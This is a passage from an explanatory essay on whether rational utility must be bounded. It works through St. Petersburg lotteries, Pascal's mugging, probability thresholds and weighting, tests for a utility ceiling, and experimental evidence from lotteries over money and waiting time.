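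If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, Christiano needs only the much weaker principle that a mixture is worse than a sure outcome if all its parts are worse than that outcome, and better if all its parts are better. For example, let A have utility 0, and let a lottery give utilities of 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on.

We can group the first prize with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. The first pair is a two-thirds chance of 1 and a one-third chance of −3, with an expected utility of −1/3. The second pair has an expected utility of −3, and every later pair is also worse than A, so the whole lottery should be worse than A. But we can instead leave the first prize on its own and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on. The first prize is better than A, and the pairs have expected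 utilities of 1, 9, 81 and so on, so the lottery should be better than A.

An agent who thinks that happiness and suffering can both increase without limit faces a harder problem than one who only wants ever more money. She has to give up this weaker principle, restrict the lotteries she ranks, or abandon one of her views about extreme outcomes.

### Keeping utility unbounded

The most direct way to keep unbounded utility is to restrict the lotteries the theory covers. Allowing only lotteries with finitely many outcomes blocks every proof above. A weaker restriction allows infinitely many outcomes as long as the expected utility is finite. For instance, if an outcome of utility 2^n has probability 2/3^n for n = 1, 2, 3, ..., the prizes have no upper limit but the expected utility is 4. *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* notes that such a restriction must exclude distributions in which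 extreme outcomes remain too likely, including some popular in models of climate change.

Savage's theory requires an agent to rank every possible act, meaning every assignment of outcomes to states. Cassese (2023), in *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles*, requires her to rank far fewer acts and shows that expected utility can then represent her preferences even if some acts have outcomes of unbounded utility. The representation may need an additional term, which Cassese calls a bubble, for the value an act gets from its unbounded part.

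An agent who thinks she might face a lottery with infinitely many prizes can't easily justify leaving it out of her preferences. In a comment on MichaelStJules's post, tailcalled objects that Savage requires preferences over physically impossible acts. MichaelStJules replies that we could be wrong about physics, so "impossible" usually means very improbable. If an agent with unbounded utility thinks there is even a one-in-10^100 chance that she will receive Menger's lottery after making a cup of tea, then making tea has infinite expected utility. To exclude the lottery in a principled way, she has to explain why its probability is exactly zero, or why the probability of very large prizes falls fast enough to keep expected utility finite.

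She could instead weaken dominance or Countable Independence for infinite lotteries. She could treat all lotteries with infinite expected utility as equally good, but then she would not care whether a St. Petersburg ticket paid an extra dollar at every result. She could also keep Countable Independence only for lotteries that are not better than all their own prizes. That avoids the contradictions but leaves her exposed to losses like Lin's.

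The economist Lloyd Shapley thought the St. Petersburg paradox was the wrong place to look for a bound. He argued that we can change the lottery so that its utilities are bounded and still use it against linear utility of money. For example, a version that stops after 1,000 tosses has a largest prize, but someone with linear utility would pay $1,000 for it, which still seems far too much.

According to Shapley, the logical difficulty with unbounded utility arises even without a lottery. In his game Blank Check, a player can write any sum on a cheque. She has no best choice, because a larger sum is always better. An agent with the bounded utility function x/(1 + x) has no best choice either, but she gives up almost no utility by writing a trillion, while an agent with unbounded utility misses out on an unlimited amount of it whatever she writes.

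In 2009, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane identified another problem with unbounded utility. As Russell and Isaacs summarise the result, unbounded utility conflicts with the assumption that only the probabilities of outcomes matter, given a few other modest-looking assumptions.

An example with three tickets shows the conflict. Ticket Z is an ordinary St. Petersburg ticket. We toss a separate coin for tickets X and Y. If it lands heads, X pays $2 and Y pays twice what Z pays. If it lands tails, X pays twice what Z pays and Y pays $2. X and Y each have a 1/2 chance of paying $2, a 1/4 chance of paying $4 and so on, just like Z. If only probabilities matter, Lin should be indifferent between all three. But X and Y together always pay exactly $2 more than twice what Z pays. If Lin holds two copies of Z and swaps one for X and the other for Y, she should gain nothing, since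 neither swap alone gains her anything, yet she gains $2 for certain.

If the expected prize were finite, the three tickets could not have the same probabilities and still differ in this way, because the average gain from the two swaps would have to be zero. Lin can avoid this problem by caring about which coin decides her prize as well as about the probabilities, but then her preferences are no longer over lotteries in our sense.

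### Evidence or constraint

A tester can't observe whether an agent satisfies these axioms, since they cover infinitely many lotteries, most of which nobody could offer her. An agent who has never violated an axiom in ordinary choices may still violate one when a lottery has infinitely many prizes. If we call her utility bounded because rational preferences must satisfy the axioms, we are placing a constraint on her preferences rather than reporting them.

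Some arguments for a bound do appeal to evidence. Some researchers cited by Yukalov argue that neurons can fire only so fast, so the subjective value of a reward can't keep rising forever. That limit could cap how intensely a person feels about a reward, but it doesn't settle how she would choose between saving a billion strangers and saving a trillion, since she could prefer the second without feeling a thousand times more strongly about it. Russell and Isaacs consider it far from clear that people have bounded utility, and add that a theory of rational choice must also cover merely possible people whose preferences differ from ours.

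An agent's reaction to the proofs can still be evidence of whether her utility function is bounded. Suppose a donor thinks each additional life saved matters as much as the last, and also finds dominance and continuity compelling. The proofs show that she can't hold all these views about every countable lottery, but they don't show which one to give up. If she decides that lives beyond some number must count for less, and would choose accordingly, we have some evidence that her considered preferences are bounded. If she decides instead that dominance fails for infinite lotteries, she can keep valuing every life equally in every finite lottery, and her utility is unbounded.

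## Other reasons for refusing a tiny chance

A person who says that no prize would make her give up a sure good for a one-in-a-million chance may have a ceiling on her utility. Or she may doubt that anyone would deliver the prize, ignore chances that small, or refuse to risk the sure good at all. These explanations predict the same answer to the standard test but different answers to other questions. Below, A has utility 0 and B has utility 1 unless stated otherwise, so an agent who maximises expected utility accepts a chance p of X when p × u(X) is greater than 1.

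### Doubting the promise

When a stranger promises a prize, the agent has to judge for herself how likely she is to get it. Let c(X) be her probability of receiving X if she gives up B. She refuses every promise if

c(X) × u(X) < 1 for every X

An agent with unbounded utility can meet this condition if her belief falls at least as fast as her utility grows and the product of the two stays below 1.

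Suppose the stranger in Pascal's mugging asks for the agent's wallet, which is worth one happy day to her, and that she values every happy day equally. If she thinks the probability that he will keep a promise of n days is 1/(1,000 × n), then the probability is one in a million for 1,000 days and one in 10^21 for 10^18 days. Either way, she expects to gain a thousandth of a day, so she keeps her wallet.

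Kosonen argues that if the agent gives some positive probability to the stranger delivering any finite amount of utility, the stranger can raise the promise until paying has the higher expected utility. But this doesn't follow if her probability falls as the promise grows. In the example, she gives every promise a positive probability, but none is large enough to make paying worthwhile. Raising the promise works only if her probability falls more slowly than the utility grows. If her probability for a promise of n days were 1/(1,000 × √n), she would hand over her wallet for any promise of more than a million days.

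Some people in debates about Pascal's mugging propose that the probability we assign to a promise should shrink in proportion to its size. One argument is that very few people can have power over very many others. If one person's decision settles the fate of N others, only one of those N + 1 people makes the decision, so anyone should start with a probability of at most about 1/N that she is the one. This argument covers promises to help many people, but it's less clear why it should cover a promise of many days for the agent herself. It also keeps expected utility bounded only if the agent's utility grows no faster than N. If helping N people has a utility of N², a probability of 1/N gives an expected utility of N, which grows without limit.

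An agent who refuses out of disbelief can change her mind after fairly modest evidence. Suppose the stranger who promised 10^18 days performs a trick that is 2,000 times more likely if he has magical powers than if he is lying. Her probability that he is telling the truth rises from one in 10^21 to about one in 5 × 10^17. She is still almost certain that he is lying, but her expected gain is now two days, so she accepts his offer.

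Kosonen's essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a different way to reject the promise, called knowledge-based discounting. The agent takes for granted everything she knows, then maximises expected utility. If she knows that the stranger won't deliver, the promise, however large it is, adds nothing to the expected utility of paying.

We can distinguish disbelief from bounded utility by replacing the stranger's promise with a chance that the agent accepts as genuine. We can let her inspect the machine that makes the draw and ask her to suppose that the winner certainly receives the prize. An agent who was only sceptical will now accept if the prize is good enough, but an agent with bounded utility will still refuse if the chance is below her probability floor.

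### Ignoring small probabilities

An agent may accept the stated odds and still treat a small enough chance as no chance at all. If her *probability threshold* is t, she values a chance p of X, otherwise A, at

- p × u(X) if p is at least t
- 0 if p is below t

An agent may also refuse a tiny chance of X because she treats probabilities below some threshold as zero. Below that threshold, u(X) has no effect on her choice, so no prize is good enough, even if her utility is unbounded. Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) recommends discounting very small probabilities to zero, whatever the utilities, because maximising expected utility without doing so can leave people needlessly poor and close to death.

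*Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (Neugebauer 2010) traces the idea to James Bernoulli, who called something morally certain if its probability was so close to complete certainty that nobody could perceive the difference. He wanted magistrates to decide whether 99/100 was enough or 999/1000 was necessary. His nephew Nicolas thought that small enough probabilities should count as zero in the St. Petersburg lottery too. The table lists thresholds that Neugebauer and Kosonen report.

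| Proposed by | Threshold | Reason or context |
|---|---|---|
| Nicolas Bernoulli | 1 in 64 | The St. Petersburg lottery |
| D'Alembert | 1 in 128 | People wouldn't risk much money on such a chance |
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | Roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day |
| Daniel Bernoulli | 1 in 100,000 | A more cautious version of Buffon's threshold |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | Difference between the chances of dying within a day at 47 and at 37 |
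| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | A personal choice, within reason |

Nicolas Bernoulli admitted that the limit below which a chance counts as zero could not be precise, since a chance of 1/100 is not much closer to zero than a chance of 1/99.

A threshold explains a refusal only if the chance is below it. Buffon's threshold would explain why someone turns down a one-in-a-million chance of any prize, but Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion is far too low to explain it. Kosonen objects that an agent with Monton's threshold and unbounded utility would still give up any finite good for a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of a sufficiently better one. This seems no more reasonable than accepting a slightly smaller chance.

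We can tell a threshold from a ceiling by keeping the chance and the extreme prize the same and making the sure prize smaller. Consider again the bounded agent whose utility for x units is x/(1 + x), with nothing as her baseline. She prefers a thousandth of a unit for sure to a one-in-a-million chance of a trillion units, but she takes the chance if the sure prize is less than about a millionth of a unit. In general, a bounded agent accepts the gamble once B is close enough to A, because even a tiny chance of X has some value to her. A threshold agent gives this chance no value, so she takes B however small it is.

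This test needs a sure prize that we can make as small as we like, such as minutes of holiday. B must also remain better than A. If we offer the chance for free, an agent who follows the simplest threshold rule is indifferent. An agent who follows what Kosonen calls lexical discounting takes it, because she uses tiny chances to break ties, but she wouldn't give up a penny for it.

An agent with unbounded utility and a threshold of one in a million also has a probability floor of one in a million for every pair of outcomes A and B, whereas the floors of an agent with bounded utility depend on the pair. When the bounded agent's floors are small, they roughly add up. If her floor is one in a million for going from no holiday to one week, and the same for going from one week to two, it must be about two in a million for going from no holiday to two weeks.

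An agent can have both a ceiling and a threshold, in which case her floor is the higher of the two floors they would produce separately. Suppose her threshold is one in a million and her ceiling is 1,000 times as far above A as B is. The ceiling then sets her floor at one in 1,000. If B were 100,000 times closer to A in utility, the ceiling alone would give a floor of one in 100 million, but the threshold would keep it at one in a million.

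Threshold agents also violate independence. Suppose an agent with Buffon's threshold prefers a one-in-1,000 chance of X to B for sure, but has only a one-in-100 chance of getting to make this choice and gets A otherwise. If she has to decide in advance, she ignores the gamble's one-in-100,000 chance of X but not the other option's one-in-100 chance of B. She therefore chooses B in advance but would switch to the gamble if she got to make the choice. A bounded agent who maximises expected utility would choose the same option both times. Kosonen shows that these reversals can leave threshold agents paying for something they could have kept for free.

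The simplest threshold rule also fails when every outcome is unlikely. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game that pays K dollars, where K is a random whole number between −1 and some large number N. If N is 99,998, there are 100,000 possible results, each with a probability of one in 100,000. An agent with Buffon's threshold would ignore all of them, although the game pays about $50,000 on average and she can't lose more than $1.

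An agent can avoid this through what Kosonen calls tail discounting, which ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two ends. But Cibinel's *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that any procedure for deciding which unlikely outcomes to ignore either gives fanatical verdicts itself or leads to cyclic preferences. Barrington's *Deontological decision theory* (2022) also argues that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities makes it much harder to decide rationally. These are objections to adopting a threshold, but people may have one even if it is irrational.

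Ignoring chances below a threshold can make an agent's utility look bounded below as well as above. An agent who ignores chances under one in 10,000 will accept a one-in-100,000 chance of any loss in return for a trivial gain. In one of Kosonen's examples, someone at a celebration fires a gun into the air. Everyone nearby enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and the chance that the bullet hits any particular person is negligible. If they all ignore that chance, each of them should welcome the shot, even though the bullet will almost certainly hit someone.

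### Distorting probabilities

An agent who gives a probability p the weight w(p) accepts the chance of X if

w(p) × u(X) > 1

Suppose w(p) is positive for every positive p, and her utility is unbounded above. Then for any positive p, she accepts some X whose utility is greater than 1/w(p). Her probability floor is therefore zero, just as it would be without weighting, although weighting can make her demand a much better prize.

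If her utility does have a ceiling, weighting changes the floor we measure. Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 times as far above A as B is. Without weighting, her floor is 0.1%. If w(p) is √p, her floor falls to one in a million, and a tester who ignored the weighting would think the ceiling was a million times as far above A as B is. If w(p) is p², her floor rises to about 3.2%, and the same tester would think the ceiling was only about 32 times as far above A as B is.

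Neugebauer makes a similar point about infinite lotteries. Menger conjectured that people underweight small probabilities, and he also assumed that they treat sufficiently small ones as zero. Without that cut-off, prizes that grow fast enough outweigh the falling weights, and the lottery again has infinite value.

In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people overweight small probabilities but can first discard extremely unlikely outcomes, so the theory includes something like a threshold. Their 1992 version uses a continuous weighting function. According to Neugebauer, this version can't explain the St. Petersburg paradox, because the value of the prizes is unbounded and the theory overweights even extremely small probabilities.

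In practice, a tester may not be able to distinguish severe underweighting from a threshold. Suppose w(p) is 2^(1 − 1/p). A chance of one half then has a weight of one half, but a chance of one in 1,000 has a weight of 2^−999. An agent who values every unit equally would give up 1 unit for that smaller chance if the prize were large enough, but it would have to be more than 5 × 10^300 units, which nobody could offer.

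Probability weighting can also hide a utility ceiling. Suppose an agent gives every positive probability a weight of at least 1%. If her ceiling is 1,000 times as far above A as B is, she will accept any positive chance of a good enough prize, so the standard test would show no floor. The doubling chain uses only coin flips, so it would still end, provided she gives a 50% chance a weight below 1.

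The earlier check with three pairs of moderate outcomes can reveal weighting. If w(p) is √p, the answers of the agent with utility x/(1 + x) change from 50.5%, 81.6% and 90.9% to 25.5%, 66.6% and 82.6%. An expected-utility maximiser who gave the first two of these new answers would give about 75.1% for the third, not 82.6%, so the tester can tell that the agent is not maximising expected utility. Some weighting functions, such as 1 − (1 − p)², pass this check, so it is safer to compare her answers with utilities from the tradeoff method.

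### Infinite and ranked values

Another agent might refuse because B has a kind of value that always takes priority over anything more that X offers. Suppose each outcome has two utilities, and she compares lotteries by the first and uses the second only to break ties. Let A be death, with utilities (0, 0); B be survival, with (1, 0); and X be survival with a fortune, with (1, m). A lottery that gives X with probability p and A otherwise has expected utilities of (p, p × m). Since p is less than 1, B has the higher first utility, so she refuses the lottery however large the fortune is, whether p is one in a million or 99.9999%.

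We can distinguish such an agent from a bounded one by making the risk smaller instead of the prize larger. For any X better than B, a bounded agent accepts the gamble once the risk of A is small enough. For example, an agent with utility x/(1 + x) will give up a sure 9 units for a 95% chance of 99 units and a 5% chance of nothing. The agent with ranked values refuses at any risk above zero. She violates continuity, because no mixture of X and A is better than B for her. A threshold agent, unlike her, ignores the risk once it falls below the threshold and accepts the gamble.

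We can represent similar preferences with a single utility if we allow infinite numbers. Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, use the surreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small numbers as well as ordinary ones and follow the usual rules of arithmetic. Let ω be an infinite surreal number, and let A, B and X have utilities of 0, ω and ω + m. The indifference probability is then

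p*(X) = ω / (ω + m) = 1 − m / (ω + m)

The probability she requires is less than 1 by an infinitely small amount, so she refuses the gamble at every ordinary probability below 1. Chen and Rubio keep a version of the continuity axiom by allowing infinitely small differences in probability.

They use surreal numbers because the ordinary symbol for infinity can't distinguish between some gambles that differ in value. Suppose one coin flip gives infinite utility or nothing, and another gives infinite utility or 10,000. Both have an expected utility of infinity, although the second is clearly better. With surreal numbers, their expected utilities are 0.5ω and 0.5ω + 5,000, so the second ranks higher.

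Lehmann also allows infinite utilities but ignores differences that are infinitely small in proportion to the total. He imagines two lotteries with the same chance of a week in Hawaii. Losers get nothing in the first lottery and a free copy of their favourite magazine in the second. Independence requires anyone who wants the magazine to prefer the second lottery, but Lehmann thinks that someone focused on the holiday could reasonably be indifferent. A tester can therefore ask whether the agent cares about a consolation prize. A bounded agent who maximises expected utility always cares about a consolation prize that she prefers to nothing.

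Lehmann's reply that Aumann's argument counts only against unbounded utilities also relies on infinite utilities. An agent's refusals at tiny probabilities don't show whether the difference in utility between death and a long, happy life is finite or infinite. To find out, we have to offer her smaller benefits in return for ever smaller risks of death. If she accepts some risk for an ordinary benefit, survival isn't infinitely more valuable to her than that benefit. An infinite difference better explains the choices of people who refuse any risk of death.

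If X is infinitely better than B, the agent instead accepts any positive chance of X, however small. Lehmann notes that Pascal's wager has this form, with eternal bliss as the prize. An agent with unbounded but finite utility also accepts arbitrarily small chances, but only if the prize gets better as the chance shrinks.

### Prizes that are hard to imagine or can't exist

A thousand quadrillion days is about 2.7 quadrillion years, or roughly 200,000 times the present age of the universe. Someone who hears this number may simply picture a very long retirement. If g(X) is the prize she pictures when we describe X, she refuses when

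p × u(g(X)) < 1

If the agent can only picture outcomes up to some limit, u(g(X)) may have an upper bound even if u(X) does not. Her answers would then be the same as those of an agent whose utility function is bounded.

To test whether someone refused because she couldn't imagine the prize, we can describe it in years instead of days, or work up to it gradually, explaining what each longer life would contain. If she changes her answer, the first one depended partly on the description, but if she doesn't, she may still be unable to imagine the prize. A refusal is better evidence that her utility has a ceiling if she can picture the prize, such as 200 years of life, but testing for a ceiling also requires her to consider every better prize.

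There may also be no prize good enough to offer. According to Neugebauer, the mathematician Joseph Bertrand suggested in 1889 that the seller of a St. Petersburg ticket could pay in grains of sand or atoms of hydrogen instead of coins, but these would run out too. Others have objected that there might not be enough time to finish the game.

Neugebauer suggests that a central bank could largely avoid the problem of limited resources by issuing more money, although this would reduce the value of everyone else's. But the real value of the prize would still be limited. Suppose there are M dollars in circulation and the bank prints another N dollars for the winner, who then has a share of all the money equal to

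N / (M + N)

If an agent receives as many newly printed dollars as already exist, she has half of the money, and if she receives 99 times as many, she has 99%. Her share never reaches 100%, so if it determines how much of the goods on sale she can buy, she can never buy all of them. Her utility for newly printed dollars is therefore bounded even if she values every additional good as much as the last.

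To find out whether an agent refuses because of limits on what money can buy, we can ask her to suppose that those limits didn't exist, or offer a different kind of prize. If she would accept a tiny chance of enough real goods but refuses the same chance of any number of printed dollars, she is refusing because of what money can buy rather than because there is a ceiling on how much she values goods.

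### Asking the questions in turn

The table shows how to separate each explanation from a ceiling. Each row assumes that the other explanations don't apply.

| Explanation | What we change | Answer if the explanation is right | Answer if utility is bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | Replace the promise with a chance she accepts as genuine | Accepts a good enough X | Refuses every X below her probability floor |
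| Probability threshold | Bring B closer to A | Always refuses | Accepts once B is close enough to A |
| Probability weighting | Compare her answers for three pairs of moderate outcomes | Usually don't fit one utility function | Fit one utility function |
| Infinite or ranked values | Reduce the risk of A | Refuses at every positive risk | Accepts once the risk is small enough |
| Failure to grasp the prize | Describe X differently or build up to it | May change her answer | Gives the same answer |
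| No such prize | Suppose X were possible, or offer another kind of prize | Accepts if X is good enough | Refuses every X below her probability floor |

Suppose Clara says she wouldn't give up one extra year of healthy life for a one-in-a-million chance of more extra years, however many. We ask her to assume that the draw is fair and that the treatment is certain to work for the winner. She still refuses, so doubt about the offer doesn't explain her answer.

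Next, we offer her a billion years as the extreme prize and make the sure prize smaller. She still refuses the gamble when the sure prize is a day or when it is two hours, but she accepts when it is half an hour. A threshold agent who ignored one-in-a-million chances would have kept the half hour.

To check for weighting, we keep the billion years as X and ask for three indifference probabilities. If losing the gamble leaves her with no extra years, she wants a 1.0% chance of winning before she will give up one sure year, and a 9.1% chance before she will give up ten. If losing leaves her with one year, she wants an 8.2% chance before she will give up ten. One utility function fits all three answers, because the chances of losing in the first and third gambles, 99.0% and 91.8%, multiply to 90.9%, which is the chance of losing in the second. The answers therefore show no sign of weighting.

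We then offer her a choice between one extra year for sure and a gamble with a 99% chance of two extra years and a 1% chance of none. She takes the gamble, so she doesn't give the first year absolute priority over the second.

She might still be failing to imagine the longest lives, so we build a doubling chain from one extra year. The next outcomes are 2.0, 4.1, 8.6, 18.8, 46 and 173 years, and there the chain stops. She can picture 173 extra years well enough to say that she wouldn't stake them on a coin flip for any longer life, and describing those longer lives in detail doesn't change her mind. If she is right about all of them, the ceiling on her utility for extra years is between 64 and 128 times as far above no extra years as one year is. (The utility function x/(100 + x), where x is the number of extra years, gives all these answers, and its ceiling is 101 times as far above no extra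 years as one year is.)

Finally, we ask her to suppose that people really could live for billions of years. She still refuses, so we instead offer her a one-in-a-million chance of ending malaria for good, and she gives up her sure year for it. Her utility for her own extra years seems to be bounded, but if her overall utility has a ceiling, it must be at least a million times as far above the baseline as that year is.

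## Evidence from lotteries over money

Clara's prizes were imaginary. Experimenters who pay real money can afford only modest prizes, so most have studied shortened versions of the St. Petersburg lottery, not tiny chances of vast sums. Television game shows offer much larger prizes.

### Nine bets in Magdeburg

Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt (2008), in *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries*, offered 30 people at the University of Magdeburg nine St. Petersburg lotteries, each with a maximum number of coin tosses. The prize started at €2 for a head on the first toss, and a player who tossed no heads won nothing. A lottery with at most N tosses had an expected prize of N euros and cost 25 cents less than that. The participants used their own money, and the experimenters picked one of each person's nine decisions at random to play for real.

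| Maximum tosses | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest prize | €2 | €4 | €8 | €16 | €32 | €64 | €128 | €256 | €512 |
| Share who accepted | 87% | 87% | 80% | 63% | 53% | 43% | 27% | 20% | 17% |

Someone who cared only about the average payout would have accepted every bet, but 26 of the 30 people refused at least one. This is good evidence that most people don't value every euro equally.

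It doesn't show that their utility has a ceiling. Consider an agent whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth, which is unbounded. If she counts only €100 as her wealth, she accepts the first five bets and refuses the other four. If she counts €500, she accepts the first seven. If W is the wealth she counts, she refuses the nine-toss bet when

½ ln(W − 6.75) + ¼ ln(W − 4.75) + … + (1/512) ln(W + 503.25) + (1/512) ln(W − 8.75) < ln W

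This holds whenever W is below about €1,664. A student who thinks only about this month's budget could easily be below that.

Even a rich agent with unbounded utility can produce the same pattern. Suppose each euro gained adds 1 to her utility and each euro lost subtracts 1.2. She accepts the first four bets and refuses the other five, whatever her wealth. An agent who values every euro equally up to a million, and gets no utility from money beyond that, accepts all nine bets although her utility is bounded. We therefore can't infer from an agent's choices on these bets how her utility behaves far beyond €512.

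### The same game with losses

*The St. Petersburg Paradox Despite Risk-seeking Preferences* (Cox, Kroll and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that reversed the game. Fifteen students could accept N euros and then toss a coin up to N times. They had to pay €2 if the first head came on the first toss, twice as much for each toss it came later, and nothing if no head came up. On average they would break even. The experimenters had paid them a €10 attendance fee two weeks earlier, so that they would be less likely to treat it as money to gamble with.

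Refusals again rose with the number of tosses. Forty percent of the students refused the one-toss game, a fair coin flip for €1, while 47% refused the two-toss game and 67% refused the three-toss game. An agent who weights losses 1.2 times as heavily as gains would refuse all of these games, so she is a poor model of the 60% who accepted the one-toss game.

In another experiment, the students risked time instead of money. Fifty of them faced a wait of 10 or 45 minutes in a cabin without a phone or a book. They could shorten it by N minutes by risking an extra 2, 4, 8 or more minutes, up to 512 in the nine-toss game. Refusals rose with N here too. A separate group of 36 students chose between safer and riskier lotteries over waiting times, and 27 took more risk than they would have if they had only wanted the shortest average wait.

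Cox, Kroll and colleagues conclude that neither diminishing utility nor neglect of small probabilities can explain the St. Petersburg paradox. People who like taking risks with their time should accept the waiting games and should find them more attractive as the number of tosses rises. Neglect of small probabilities should make people more willing to play. For example, someone who ignores chances below 1 in 32 would think the nine-toss money game gives her €9 and costs her an average of only €5.

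The argument about diminishing utility is incomplete, because the lotteries that measured the students' attitudes to risk involved waits of 5 to 60 minutes, while the nine-toss game could keep a student in the cabin for more than eight hours. Suppose the badness of waiting t minutes is t^0.8 up to an hour, and every later minute is three times as bad as the last minute of that hour. A student with these preferences would take risks in the 5-to-60-minute lotteries, switching to the riskier option at the same point as 19 of the 36 students. In the game with a 10-minute wait, she would accept up to six tosses and refuse seven, eight or nine. One utility function can therefore explain both results. It could level off or keep falling after 513 minutes, so we can't tell from her choices whether it has a lower bound.

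The argument about small probabilities is stronger, but it assumes that people treat unlikely gains and unlikely losses alike. Neugebauer quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who thought it reasonable to ignore the small chance of finding a dollar on the way to work but not the small chance of a great disaster. Someone who agrees with Samuelson could refuse the long bets in both versions.

### How small a chance do people ignore?

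Neugebauer looked for the probability below which people stop caring about a prize. Groups of students in Granada bid for a ticket that paid €1, €2, €4 and so on, up to a stated maximum. The highest bidder had to buy the ticket at the second-highest bid and play it. In theory, this rule gives bidders no reason to bid less than the ticket is worth to them.

For comparison, the last two columns of the table show what the ticket is worth to two agents who have no other wealth and use every probability as stated. One has logarithmic utility, which is unbounded, and the other has the bounded utility function x/(1 + x).

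| Highest prize | Expected prize | Median bid | Value with ln x | Value with x/(1 + x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €16 | €3.00 | €1.10 | €1.92 | €1.71 |
| €32 | €3.50 | €1.58 | €1.96 | €1.72 |
| €64 | €4.00 | €1.50 | €1.98 | €1.72 |
| €128 | €4.50 | €1.94 | €1.99 | €1.72 |
| €1,024 | €6.00 | €2.00 | €2.00 | €1.72 |

The students bid significantly more when the top prize was €32 than when it was €16, but raising it further made no significant difference. A survey of 361 people in Hannover gave a similar result. The median price people said they would pay was €1 for a ticket with a top prize of €10, €2 for a top prize of €16, and €3 for every top prize from €32 to €1,000.

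Neugebauer concludes that people ignore chances smaller than 1 in 32. He finds this more plausible than bounded utility, which he thinks would require people to find winning €32 as pleasant as winning unlimited wealth.

That objection counts only against a utility ceiling that people reach at €32. The agent with utility x/(1 + x) prefers €1,024 to €32, but the larger prize is so unlikely that it adds less than a cent to her price. The logarithmic agent's price also barely changes, although her utility has no ceiling. A probability threshold explains why the median bid rose by 48 cents between the first two groups, which neither agent's utility function does.

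The evidence that people ignore everything beyond €32 is less clear. In Granada, each comparison between two groups with higher maximums had at most a 42% chance of detecting a small difference. In the Hannover survey, the average stated price rose from €3.56 for a maximum of €32 to €5.91 for a maximum of €1,000, partly because of a few very high answers. Stated prices were also unreliable. Of the 99 people who said they would pay at least €5, only 19 bought a ticket when the interviewer offered it at that price.

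If people ignore chances below 1 in 32, their bids can't reveal a ceiling on the utility of large prizes, because every large prize in a St. Petersburg lottery is less likely than that.

People may also underestimate how often long runs of tails occur, because many expect a head after several tails. Kaivanto (2008), in *Alternation Bias and the Parameterization of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, argues that prospect theory with its usual parameters gives the St. Petersburg lottery a finite value once we allow for this bias.

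Kaivanto and Kroll (2014), in *Alternation bias and reduction in St. Petersburg gambles*, ran three experiments with real money. People valued a short St. Petersburg lottery less when it was a series of coin tosses than when it was a single draw with the same prizes and probabilities. A tester should therefore use a single draw. Alternation bias, which leads people to underestimate the probability of long runs, doesn't explain the refusals in the game with losses, because it would make the largest losses seem less likely.

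### Infinite values in other theories

Menger's lottery has infinite value for any agent who maximises expected utility with an unbounded utility function. Cox and Sadiraj show that the problem also arises in theories that transform probabilities, such as rank-dependent utility and the 1992 version of prospect theory.

In these theories, the weight of a prize depends on its rank among the prizes. It is the weight of the chance of winning at least that prize, minus the weight of the chance of winning something better. If the prizes keep increasing and the nth has a probability of 1/2^n, its weight is

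w(1/2^(n−1)) − w(1/2^n)

If each of these weights is positive and utility is unbounded above, we can choose an nth prize whose utility is at least 1 divided by its weight. Each prize then adds at least 1 to the value of the lottery, so the total is infinite. In one of Cox and Sadiraj's examples, utility is the square root of the prize and the weights come from a published experiment. The first five prizes can then be $4, $36, $96, $220 and $503.

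The dual theory in economics describes cautious behaviour without diminishing utility. The agent values every dollar equally, and her caution comes only from how she weights probabilities. Suppose she gives a probability p of winning at least a given amount a weight of p², so a 1 in 1,000 chance gets a weight of one in a million. If the nth prize in a lottery has probability 1/2^n, its weight is 3/4^n, and a prize of 4^n/3 dollars adds 1 to the lottery's value. With infinitely many such prizes, the lottery is still worth more to her than any sum of money.

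A ceiling on utility prevents this, but Cox and Sadiraj argue that it creates another problem. For any sum x, an agent with bounded utility prefers some larger, finite sum for certain to a coin flip between x and a fortune of any size. With the utility function 1 − e^(−0.07x), for example, the agent prefers a sure $32 to a coin flip between $22 and any fortune.

This choice seems absurd because her utility is already close to its ceiling at $32. If her utility for x dollars were x/(10^9 + x), she would refuse to give up a sure sum for a coin flip between nothing and a fortune, however large the fortune, only if the sure sum were at least $1 billion. That refusal is not absurd. The argument therefore counts only against utility functions that get close to their ceiling at small sums.

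Cox and Sadiraj also suggest testing a fitted utility function with an affordable lottery designed for that function. For example, a game could pay $1, $4, $16 or $64 if the first head comes on the first, second, third or fourth toss, and $256 otherwise. The average payout is $23.50, but the game is worth only $9 to someone with square-root utility, so she should prefer a sure $10. If people whose fitted utility function is a square root turn down the $10 for the game, the function is wrong even for modest prizes, and there is little reason to trust it for enormous ones.

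Such checks matter because formulas fitted to the same data can give very different values for the same gamble. Two formulas were fitted to the follow-up of Holt and Laury's experiment. An even chance of $77 or nothing is worth $4.30 under the formula with constant relative risk aversion and $15.80 under the expo-power formula. The first formula, which is unbounded, therefore implies more caution in this gamble.

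### Small bets in Calcutta

By Rabin's theorem, an agent's utility has a ceiling if the agent refuses a small bet at every level of wealth. Cox and Sadiraj describe an experiment in Calcutta that tested whether people refuse such a bet across a range of amounts. Participants chose between x rupees for sure and an even chance of x − 20 or x + 30 rupees, for values of x from 100 to 6,000. The two possible results differed by 50 rupees, about a day's pay. The researchers estimated that about half of the participants (90% confidence interval: 29% to 70%) chose the sure amount for at least four values of x in a row.

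Because x was part of the payment, these refusals have consequences even if utility depends only on income. By Rabin's reasoning, someone with concave utility who refuses at every x values an extra rupee at most two thirds as much whenever her payment rises by 50 rupees. All further income, however large, is then worth at most

50 / (1 − 2/3) = 150

times her marginal utility at the start. In other words, no fortune could be worth more to her than 150 rupees would be if each were worth as much as the first, or about three days' pay.

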